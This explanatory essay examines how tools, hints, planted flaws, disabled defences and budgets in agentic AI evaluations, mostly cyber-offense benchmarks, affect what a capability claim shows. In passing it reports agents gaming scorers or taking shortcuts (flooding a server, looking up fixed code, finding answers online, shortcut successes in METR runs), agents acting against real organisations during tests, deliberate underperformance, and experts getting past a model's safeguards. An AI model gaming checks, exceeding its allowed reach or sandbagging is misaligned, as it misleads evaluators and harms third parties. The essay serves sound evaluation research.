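# How much help from the test environment undermines a claim about what an AI agent can do

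## What does an agentic evaluation hand to the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. It might repair a program, book a flight or break into a computer. An agentic evaluation tests how well an agent does such work. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government bodies and independent research groups also run them. Some are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. The result usually reaches the public as a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can do a task under stated conditions, with some reliability and at some cost.

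Whoever builds the test chooses the agent's tools, the software on its machine, the wording of its instructions and the target it works on. Any of these choices can make the task easier than readers of the claim assume. People have argued over such choices after reports that models could copy themselves to other machines, find flaws in software and take over simulated networks.

### The parts of a test

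An agentic test has six parts: the model, the harness, the environment, the task instruction, the budget and the scorer.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the language model alone, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act by itself. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model the instruction, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output to the model and repeats. The model and harness together make up the agent. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes this as Agent = H[M], a model M running inside a harness H, so changing either one gives a different agent.

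The environment, which lies outside that formula, consists of the machines, files, networks and services the agent acts on. The task instruction states what the agent should achieve. The budget limits the time, money, attempts or tokens (fragments of words that models read and write) the agent may use. The scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

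Even an outcome is a stand-in for what the evaluator cares about. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on a test in which agents had to exploit a particular software flaw that would make a server hang. The scorer checked whether the server had stopped responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed without using the flaw, by sending the server endless random data until it went down.

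Published frameworks sort these parts differently. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups tools, means of access and budget under "operational context", the background conditions of a test. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on problems in high-energy physics, treats the environment and the cost limits as controls, which the evaluator records and varies only on purpose. Keeping these fixed is a sensible way to compare two models, but it is less helpful for judging what a model could do under different conditions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that an agent's capability is always "mediated", because the surrounding system determines which tools the model can call, which credentials it holds and whether a command runs.

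### One test from instruction to score

Suppose an evaluator designs a typical test of whether a model can break into a small company's web server. The evaluator sets up two virtual machines on a private network. One is the target, which runs a website for expense claims. The evaluator gives this website an old login component with a publicly known flaw, and puts a file containing a random string where only an administrator can read it. The other machine is the agent's workstation, which has a command line, a programming language and a scanner that lists the services on a remote computer. In the instruction, the evaluator gives the target's network address and tells the agent to obtain and submit the string. The agent gets ten attempts, each with a budget of two million tokens.

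The harness sends the model the instruction and a description of the tools. The model replies with a command to scan the target. The harness runs the command on the workstation and adds the output to the conversation, including the version number of the login component. The model recognises the version and writes a short script to exploit its flaw. The script crashes. The model reads the error message, corrects a line and runs the script again, which this time gives it administrator's rights. It opens the file and submits the string. The scorer compares the string with a stored copy and records a success. The evaluator then restores both machines to their original state and begins the next attempt. The agent succeeds in four of ten attempts, for a score of 40%.

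The evaluator supplied a good deal of that success. It gave the agent a working attack machine and an open network path to the server. It also gave the agent the server's address, so the agent never had to find the company or pick the weak machine out of fifty sound ones. The evaluator had put a flaw in the server, and the instruction gave the agent good reason to believe that some way in existed. Finding the string confirmed that the agent had finished. Nobody was watching for attacks, and the agent got a fresh copy of the target after each failure, so a failed attempt didn't make the next one harder. A real company that noticed the first attempt might have repaired the server before the second.

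### Affordances, assistance and elicitation

Everything on that list is an affordance, meaning anything the harness or the environment lets the agent do or know. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on how people might lose control of AI systems, gives email as an example. A model may be able to write to strangers and persuade them of something, but it cannot use that ability without access to an email system.

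Environment assistance is narrower. It includes only affordances that make the tested task easier than the task named in the claim, so identifying it requires knowing the claim as well as the test. The network address is part of the task if the claim is that the agent can break into a server that someone points it at, but it is substantial assistance if the claim is that the agent can find and rob vulnerable companies. The scanner hardly counts as assistance under either claim, since any attacker can download one.

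Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, a harness that guides the work, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. Some of these are also affordances, so a command line can be good elicitation in one test and assistance in another. To tell which it is, an evaluator has to ask who would be using the model and what tools they would have.

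A threat model answers that question by describing who would cause the harm, with what resources, against what target and by what steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures the actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, equipment or access. AI may add some of the missing rungs. For instance, it can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. In a test, the evaluator can add rungs too, sometimes by accident. A password in the invented test's instruction would be realistic if the threat model describes a disgruntled employee, but a lone criminal with no inside knowledge would not have it.

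### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it would do, either unprompted or when asked. The invented test measures only capability. The evaluator told the agent to break in, so its success is not evidence that it would attack a company unprompted. Neither implies the other. CSIS notes that a model may be dangerous because it obediently helps a criminal, while another may break rules but be too weak to do much damage.

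European regulation also distinguishes between them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to look at a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* cites tool access as an example of an affordance. The disputes that follow are about capability. Propensity raises a different problem, because changing the set-up may change what the model tries to do as well as how well it does it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) leaves that problem unresolved.

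### Five kinds of help

The most obvious things an evaluation gives the model are its tools and interface. An agent with a command that returns a clean list of open services has an easier task than one that must write its own scanner. Tools can also change how an agent approaches a task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that asking an agent in the prompt to check its answer had little effect on whether it did so, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially.

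Installed software and file layout are easier to overlook. In the same study, agents had to solve four problems in astrophysics and genomics using specialist models that other scientists had published. The agent had to choose the right model and write the code to run it. But the evaluators had already put every model on the machine, along with working copies of the libraries it needed and a short file that named the model and linked to its paper and code. This can save a lot of work, because another laboratory's software is often hard to get running.

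Information includes hints, background documents and step-by-step recipes. Wiedmann and colleagues tested four levels of it. At the lowest level, the agent got only the task description, though it still had the prepared software and explanatory files that were available at every level. The second level named the right specialist model, the third added how to load and call it, and the fourth added a full recipe for the task. Of the five features of the agent that they varied, information affected the score most, more than the size of the model or the time allowed.

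Permissions and starting access cover what the agent may use from the outset, such as a user account, a password, administrator's rights, or a cloud account with credit on it. In some security tests, the agent starts inside the network and doesn't have to break in. Security professionals call this assumed compromise.

An evaluator may help the agent by planting a weakness. In CVE-Bench, a set of tests, the target server runs software with a known flaw because exploiting that flaw is the task. An evaluator may also help by leaving out the people and programs that would resist an attack, so that no one reads the logs, blocks the agent's address or changes a stolen password. These defenses are often missing from cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which evaluators rehearse whole attacks.

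These kinds overlap in practice. An explanatory file is both part of the file layout and information. A permission can also provide information. CAISI let agents use the internet while they repaired faults in open-source programs, so that they could install the software they needed. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 model used that permission to look up a newer version of the program in which the fault was already fixed.

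### Safeguards and budget

Two other features of the set-up can look like help. One is the absence of safeguards, the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. A refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the skill, so evaluators often have the filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this practice in its 2026 cyber tests, where AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, could disable their filters to measure the model's underlying capability. The server in the invented test is no easier to break into with the filters off, so their absence is not environment assistance. It does limit the claim to the model itself, not the product that the public can buy. Separate tests measure how well the filters hold, and they do not always hold. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got harmful cyber content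 out of GPT-5.5 for every malicious request OpenAI had provided.

The other feature is the budget. A larger one often raises the score, sometimes by a great deal. OpenAI cites a test by AISI on a cyber range in which going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with results still rising at the upper limit. The additional tokens let the agent do more work on the same unweakened target, as extra hours would for a human attacker. A capability claim already assumes some budget, so it makes more sense to treat the budget as a condition of the result and state how often the agent succeeds with it. A budget can still be unrealistic if the actor in the threat model could never afford it, and then the claim applies only to an actor with more money. A larger budget also doesn't always help. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, who allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes,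 more time raised scores only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it.

### Why evaluators simplify

The most common reason is to save time and labour. A faithful copy of a company, with staff, years of accumulated files and a security team on shift, would take months to build, and every attempt would need the staff again. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends automated tests particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, as many evaluators are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, although this guidance from nine countries and the European Union deals mostly with simpler tests than agentic ones. The invented test uses a random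 string because a machine can easily score it, whereas a real burglar has to look for something worth stealing and recognise it.

Evaluators also need to repeat a test under the same conditions. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variation in their scores came from rerunning an identical configuration. An evaluator can therefore learn very little from a single attempt, and they collected more than 18,000. Human defenders who learned from each attempt would change the conditions from one run to the next. Fairness to the agent is another reason to control the test closely. Anthropic mentions tasks in which the instruction asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer looked in one particular place, so a capable agent could fail through no fault of its own. Evaluators can fix this by making the instruction more specific. Each such fix is reasonable, but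 it also removes some of the vagueness that the agent would meet in real work.

Safety is another reason, and the hardest to dispute. Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off set of machines, so that an attack cannot spread. AISI had still allowed internet access, because real attackers have it and agents needed to download tools. In July 2026 it found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge had acted against real people and organisations. It now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. A closed network is less realistic, and an evaluator who uses one will often have to install the tools that the agent would otherwise have downloaded.

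Finally, a simpler test can isolate one skill. If the agent in the invented test had to find the company, install its own scanner and get past a firewall before the break-in, a score of zero would not show which step had stopped it. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately. An evaluator who wants to study only the break-in has to do the earlier steps for the agent, so the score doesn't cover them.

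## When does help defeat a claim that a model can do something?

### A capability claim in full

A full capability claim has the form "system S does task T in conditions C, with reliability p, using resources k." In the invented web-server test, S is the model and its harness, and T is reading a file that only an administrator can open. C is everything the evaluator arranged, including the known address, the planted flaw, the working attack machine and the lack of defenders. For each attempt, p is 40% and k is up to two million tokens.

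A success rate means little without the amount of computing used to achieve it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the model's chance of solving it on a fixed computing budget reaches a chosen threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. The right threshold depends on the use, and an attacker who can retry cheaply can manage with a low p. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is over 99% for ten attempts at 40%. The expected number of tokens used per success is k/p, here at most five million. OpenAI advises evaluators to consider the expected cost of a success, since a low success rate may still matter if the attacker can afford the retries. But both calculations rely on the item in C that says the evaluator restores the target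 after every failure. If the company would repair its server after a single failed attack, the attacker's chance is only 40%.

A headline such as "AI can hack company servers" keeps a loose version of S and T and drops the rest. Dropping C probably misleads readers most, because they will imagine an ordinary company with staff and security software rather than the machine the evaluator built.

More careful figures can also be reported without the conditions they depend on. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, reports a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an agent can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and discounting these cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The corrected figure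 still needs to be reported with its conditions. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a published version of the measure uses comparatively clean tasks and a 50% success rate, which is too low for many real uses. They also warn that it does not measure how long an agent can safely work unattended.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 separates three claims that an evaluation might support, and each needs a different set-up.

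A claim of capability under strong elicitation means that a system can complete tasks of some type when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should supply the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, for example, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows, so a test without it would have understated what the model could do. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

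A comparative claim is that one system outperforms another under the same set-up. To test this, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. Help undermines this claim less because both systems receive it. It can still hide a difference between them if it completes the one step that only the better system could have done on its own.

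Claiming that a system's safeguards are strong means claiming that they hold against a particular kind of attacker, so the evaluator should attack them as strongly as that attacker credibly could. The AISI experts who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that maintained their attack pattern throughout a long interaction. That help was appropriate, since an expert attacker could build the same thing. OpenAI says that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

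A test result that supports one kind of claim may not support another. For instance, a low score in a standardised comparison is weak evidence about the most a model could do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token limit that stops an agent early. The limit makes the score a poor measure of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. The score may still be accurate for that exact model, harness and budget, but it may not hold for a different model, harness or budget.

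### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines, starting from two cases in psychology. In the first, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Removing the need for manual skill had revealed knowledge they already had. In the second, a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky might have been unable to speak only because of his vocal tract, so researchers taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became safer to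 conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it doesn't depend on a machine having knowledge in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A competent model may still fall short because of "auxiliary factors", which are not part of that competence. They compare this to a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper.

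An example from Millière and Rathkopf shows how hard it can be to say which factors are auxiliary. Language models did as well as people on puzzles that ask for the next step in a pattern of letters. Critics then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. The original researchers replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf also regard counting as an auxiliary demand. On that view, giving the model a programming tool would be a fair way to test whether it can reason by analogy. But if the claim were that the model can solve the shuffled puzzles by itself, the tool would be doing part of what the model is claimed to do.

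Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". A model tries to do X, in their sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. They treat prompts and most of the harness as background conditions, but allow that a sufficiently complex harness makes a new system.

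The "tries" clause excludes successes that happen for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin's test is to change the input and see how the output changes. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. An evaluator could run a similar check in the web-server test by moving the flaw to a different component. An agent that had been exploiting the flaw would have to change its attack, while one that had been reading the secret string from a stray log file would keep doing so.

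This rules out help that gives away the answer, but it allows much other help. A model counts as able under just one favourable set of conditions, and an agent that follows a detailed recipe intelligently may well pass the test. Harding and Sharadin partly deal with this by separating a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but can't do so in that product. They also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about users to another paper, but most threat models are about users, so their account isn't enough to decide whether help has defeated a claim about danger.

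Their account also conflicts with the usual practice of comparing models under identical conditions. They argue that a fair comparison should give each model the conditions that suit it best, because the same conditions can obstruct one model more than another. OpenAI agrees that a harness made for each task and system would be ideal for eliciting the best performance, but calls this impractical at present. Results from a shared harness therefore support the claim that one model did better in that harness, which is weaker than the claim that it is more capable.

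### Accommodation and modification

Schools and examination boards face a similar problem when they decide what help to give candidates with disabilities. The 2014 edition of AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main US testing standards, distinguishes accommodations from modifications. With an accommodation, the test still measures the intended skill, and the scores remain comparable with everyone else's. A modification changes the skill being measured, so the scores may not be comparable.

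Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, distinguishes target skills, which a test is designed to measure, from access skills, which a candidate needs to take the test. Help should make up only for missing access skills. A student with poor sight may have someone read the questions aloud in a history exam, because the exam is about history, but in a reading exam the same help may replace the skill being tested. *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests* describes the fear that such an exam would measure "oral comprehension" instead of reading comprehension.

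For an agent, access skills include writing commands in the format the harness requires. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) observe in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* that examiners often take access skills for granted, and designers of agent tests can do the same. An evaluator who corrects a badly documented command format makes an accommodation, but supplying the attack script is a modification if the claim is that the agent can write one.

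Lovett cautions that it is often unclear whether an adjustment has kept scores comparable, and treats this as an empirical question. If the help also raises the scores of candidates without a disability, the examiner should ask again whether it interferes with the target skill. Evaluators could adapt this check by giving the same help to several models. If only the models that kept getting the command format wrong improve, the help has probably removed an obstacle, but if every model improves, it may have done some of the task.

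In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to agents. They argue that a score supports a capability claim only if success requires the capability. In one benchmark task, an agent had to devise an efficient sorting procedure, but the task description pointed out that the best solution was already public. The agent submitted the published solution, with no sign of an independent search, and received full marks. However, an exposed answer does not, in their view, invalidate a run in which the agent never used it.

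Even if the help doesn't change which skill is tested, passing the test is not enough to show that an agent is dangerous. Lovett notes that a person's score with an accommodation may not predict their performance at work, where the accommodation may not exist. Similarly, a claim that an agent is dangerous depends on whether someone using it to cause harm would have the same help.

### A criterion

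Together, these two concerns imply that help defeats a claim when it performs a step that the claim credits to the agent and that the actor in the threat model could not supply. Removing the need for a step counts as performing it. For example, an evaluator who leaves out a firewall has handled the step of getting past it, just as if they had shown the agent a way through.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the evaluator gives an agent a stolen password to test whether a criminal gang could use the agent to rob a company. Getting in may be a step that the claim credits to the agent, but if gangs like this one can buy such passwords, the help does not defeat the claim that the gang could carry out the robbery with the agent. Suppose instead that the claim is only that the agent can find faults in a program when given its source code. An outside attacker might have no way to get the code,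 but the help does not defeat the claim because the claim never credited the agent with getting the code. We can infer little from that claim about outside attackers, however.

Some claims are about a threat model in which the agent acts with no person behind it. For those claims, the evaluator has to ask whether the agent could have done the step alone.

A pre-installed compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, usually does not undermine a claim that an agent can write a working attack. Building a compiler is not part of that claim, and any attacker can download one for free. A pre-installed compiler may undermine a claim that the agent can operate unaided on whatever machine it reaches, because on a stripped-down device with no compiler and no internet connection, obtaining one could be the hardest part of the job.

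Hints are less clear-cut, because their effect depends on the claim and on who would be using the agent. Suppose the instructions tell the agent that the fault is in the login component. This does not affect a claim that the agent can exploit a fault that someone has pointed out. But if the claim is that the agent can find faults, it has been given part of the answer. The result then fails to show that a novice could use the agent to find and exploit the fault, because a novice could not have supplied the hint. It still stands for a professional who had already narrowed down the problem and could have supplied it. If the hint only repeats what a free scanner reports within a minute, nearly anyone could supply it, and the result stands for them too.

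Disabling a defence is usually the most damaging of the three. If the target company runs software that blocks any address that sends too many suspicious requests, and the evaluator switches it off so that runs finish sooner, the agent avoids an obstacle that a real attacker would have to get past. Success then does not show that the agent can break into this company. It may show that the agent can break into companies without such software, and how much that matters depends on how many there are. The exception for unused help applies if the logs show that the agent sent too few requests to trigger the software, because switching it off then made no difference to that run.

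The criterion cannot settle a claim that leaves out its conditions, because nobody can tell which steps the agent is supposed to have done itself. An evaluator who notices that the help was too generous can also abuse the criterion by narrowing the claim, without saying so, to what the agent did do. Writing down the claim and the threat model before the test makes this harder.

### Help that only shortens a step

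Much of the help in real tests does only part of a step for the agent. Suppose an agent has to send commands to an industrial controller with a 900-page manual, and the evaluator gives it the 20 pages that matter. The agent still has to understand the commands and use them correctly, but it has much less to search through.

This help is usually best counted as extra tokens the agent would have needed without it. If the agent could have found the right pages itself with another three million tokens, the claim still holds with three million added to k. If it could not have found them within any practical token budget, the evaluator has in effect done the search. Evaluators can find out which is the case with an ablation, repeating the test without the help and, here, with a larger token budget.

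Exam boards face a similar question when deciding whether to allow extra time. Research summarised for NAGB, the board that oversees the main US national school tests, suggests that extra time may be appropriate in a reading test as long as the test does not measure reading speed. Lovett advises boards to ask subject experts and the people who use the scores whether speed is part of the skill. For an agent, the threat model should determine whether speed matters. It hardly matters if the attacker can work for months unnoticed. But if the company's staff would respond to a break-in within an hour, an agent that needs two hours without the help cannot do the task, so the shortened step defeats the claim.

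Shortening a task can also make an agent more likely to complete it. If a task takes 20 actions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it will complete the task about 36% of the time. If the task is cut to 10 actions, the rate rises to about 60%, although the agent is no better at any single action. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect may be smaller. An evaluator who adjusts only the cost and keeps the 60% rate will overstate how often the agent succeeds without help.

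### What success and failure show

When an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a task unaided, the amount of help it had determines whether a success or a failure is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that an able model succeeds in 60% of unaided attempts and an unable one in 2%, and that heavy help raises these rates to 95% and 70%. The strength of the evidence from one attempt is the ratio between the two models' chances of that result. Without help, a success is 30 times as likely from the able model as from the unable one, while a failure is about 2.5 times as likely from the unable model. With heavy help, a success is only about 1.4 times as likely from the able model, while a failure is 6 times as likely from the unable one.

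| Result of one attempt | Chance if able | Chance if unable | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with little help | 60% | 2% | 30 to 1 for ability |
| Success with heavy help | 95% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 for ability |
| Failure with little help | 40% | 98% | 2.5 to 1 against ability |
| Failure with heavy help | 5% | 30% | 6 to 1 against ability |

Success with little help is strong evidence because few explanations other than ability remain, but evaluators still need to check those few. Kirgis and colleagues cite security agents that found the secret strings for their challenges in online blogs, which took very little hacking skill. Zhu and Cai also stress that a single success is weak evidence of reliability. It shows that the task is feasible for that system, but the evaluator needs repeated attempts to estimate p, the probability of success.

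Success with heavy help is weak evidence for the full claim, because a model without the claimed ability would often succeed with the same help. It can be good evidence for a narrower claim. For example, an agent that exploits a fault after the evaluator has pointed it out has shown that it can exploit that fault.

An agent's failure with little help is weak evidence that it lacks a skill, because something else may have been missing, as in Firestone's example of the babies. This is common in agent tests. In the studies that Kirgis and colleagues review, errors in using tools sometimes accounted for half or more of failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%.

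Failure with heavy help corresponds to Nim's case, where the evaluator has removed the obstacles and the agent still fails. This is good evidence of inability only if the elicitation was sound, because help with one step doesn't fix a fault elsewhere in the set-up. Suppose that a broken tool ruins half of the attempts in the example above, whichever model is running. With heavy help, the able model now fails about 53% of the time and the unable one 65%. Failure is then weaker evidence of inability, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely from the unable model as from the able one, down from 6 times. A model that refuses the task or deliberately does badly weakens the evidence in the same way.

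An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore begin with generous help and a carefully checked set-up. If the agent fails repeatedly, the evaluator has little need to build a more realistic test. If it succeeds, the evaluator has to rerun the test without any help that both performed a step credited to the agent and would be unavailable from the actor.

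## What changes when the model is told where the software flaw is?

To break into a program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code or data that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. An evaluator who tells the agent where the flaw is has done the first step for it.

Whether it matters that the model is told where the flaw is depends on which kind of flaw the claim is about. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers don't yet know about, so an attacker has to find it. A one-day flaw is already public, so an attacker can look it up and use it against the many users who have not yet installed the patch. Telling the model where the flaw is therefore defeats a claim that an agent can carry out zero-day attacks from start to finish, but not a claim that it can exploit one-day flaws.

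### Early tests with and without hints

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent fifteen one-day flaws and five attempts at each. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it was given their public descriptions, and 7%, or one in fifteen, when it was not. Without the descriptions, it still identified the right flaw in a third of cases but usually failed to exploit it, so the descriptions apparently helped with building the exploit as well as finding the flaw. The 87% figure is relevant to claims about one-day flaws, and the 7% figure to claims about zero-day flaws.

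Cybench (Zhang et al., 2024) consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the agent has to recover a hidden string. In the unguided mode the agent gets only the task, while in the guided mode it also gets a series of smaller questions that lead towards the string. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks unguided and 17.5% guided, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. These are differences of two tasks and one task, so they may be due to chance. The questions were more useful for measuring partial progress, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 44% of them.

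CyberGym (Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software. In each, the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can be given one of four levels of help. At the lowest level it gets only the program's source code. The standard level adds a written description of the flaw, the third adds a record of the crash the flaw causes, and the fourth adds the patch. An agent built on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.5% of tasks with the code alone and 9.4% with the description, and it did better still at the two highest levels. The levels rank the help but don't measure how much each one provides, as a count in bits would.

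In 2025, OpenAI ran each of its cyber range exercises in three versions: a normal one, one with hints (a rough plan of the attack), and one with solver code (part of a program that carries out the attack). Its o3 and o4-mini models completed neither of two exercises in the normal version, but did better with help. Success with hints shows that an agent can carry out someone else's plan, while success with solver code may show only that it can finish someone else's program.

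The public tests have largely become too easy for current models. *Section 3*, a page of notes on Anthropic's technical report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's CyberGym score as 83%, against 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considers both CyberGym and Cybench essentially saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise. The public Cybench leaderboard reports unguided scores, so guidance could now add very little to them. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the co-founder of a security company whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

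In CyberGym, the description of the flaw also limits what counts as success. According to Epoch AI, the strongest models can crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. They score lower because they must trigger the flaw in the description, and the instructions don't make this very clear. About 5% of the descriptions are also too vague to identify the flaw. GPT-4.1 needed the description to make any real progress, but a much stronger model may lose marks for finding a different flaw by itself.

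### GPT-6 Astra with and without the flaw

Evaluators have tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026, on some tasks that supply the flaw and others that don't.

ExploitBench gives the agent the location of the flaw. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, which shows what was wrong with the code (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). V8's own defences stay on. The scorer awards credit for 16 capabilities, from simply triggering the flaw to taking full control of the V8 process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

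Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. Each gives the agent an objective on real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no set route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones.

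| Test | What the agent receives | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A known flaw | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | A known but recent flaw | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber | An objective on a real system | 38% | 15% |

The fall from 100% to 38% is not a reliable measure of how much being told the flaw helps, because Astra's score fell almost as far on a newer version of ExploitBench that still supplied the flaw. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the older flaws in its training data, so it built a set of 20 flaws from the preceding three months, on which Astra scored 39%. Memory may explain part of the drop, but OpenAI also notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's conditions. The similarity between this 39%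 and the 38% on FrontierCyber doesn't show that the hint doesn't help, either.

ExploitGym gives the agent even more help, yet Astra scored far below its 100% on ExploitBench. The agent gets an input that already triggers the flaw, and the standard set-up turns off several defences. However, ExploitGym's 898 flaws are not limited to those known to allow full control. Its creators told Epoch AI they estimate that 60–70% do in the standard set-up. If the true figure is 65%, Astra exploited about two-thirds of the flaws it could have exploited.

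FrontierCyber also gives agents some help. Some of its challenges can be solved with a known flaw, and in one case the evaluators had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. Irregular points out that a complete attack would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. The difficulty grades are predictions, and they seem rough, since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Budgets also differ. ExploitBench normally limits an agent to 300 turns, and Sol's score on the recent flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

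These results support two narrower conclusions. Astra beat Sol on every test in the table, whether or not it was told the flaw. Astra can also find some flaws without being told, since Irregular reports that it discovered and exploited several zero-day flaws, including one in a widely used database system. To learn how much the hint helps, an evaluator would have to use the same FrontierCyber targets throughout, naming the flaw in half the runs and withholding it in the rest.

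The two organisations' conclusions about well-defended systems are harder to reconcile. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. The targets may have been different. The experts may also have helped by choosing promising targets or suggesting where to look, and OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how much direction they gave. That matters because OpenAI's threshold for a critical cyber capability requires the model to work without human intervention.

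### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

A dispute over the same issue began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in attacks on simulated networks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

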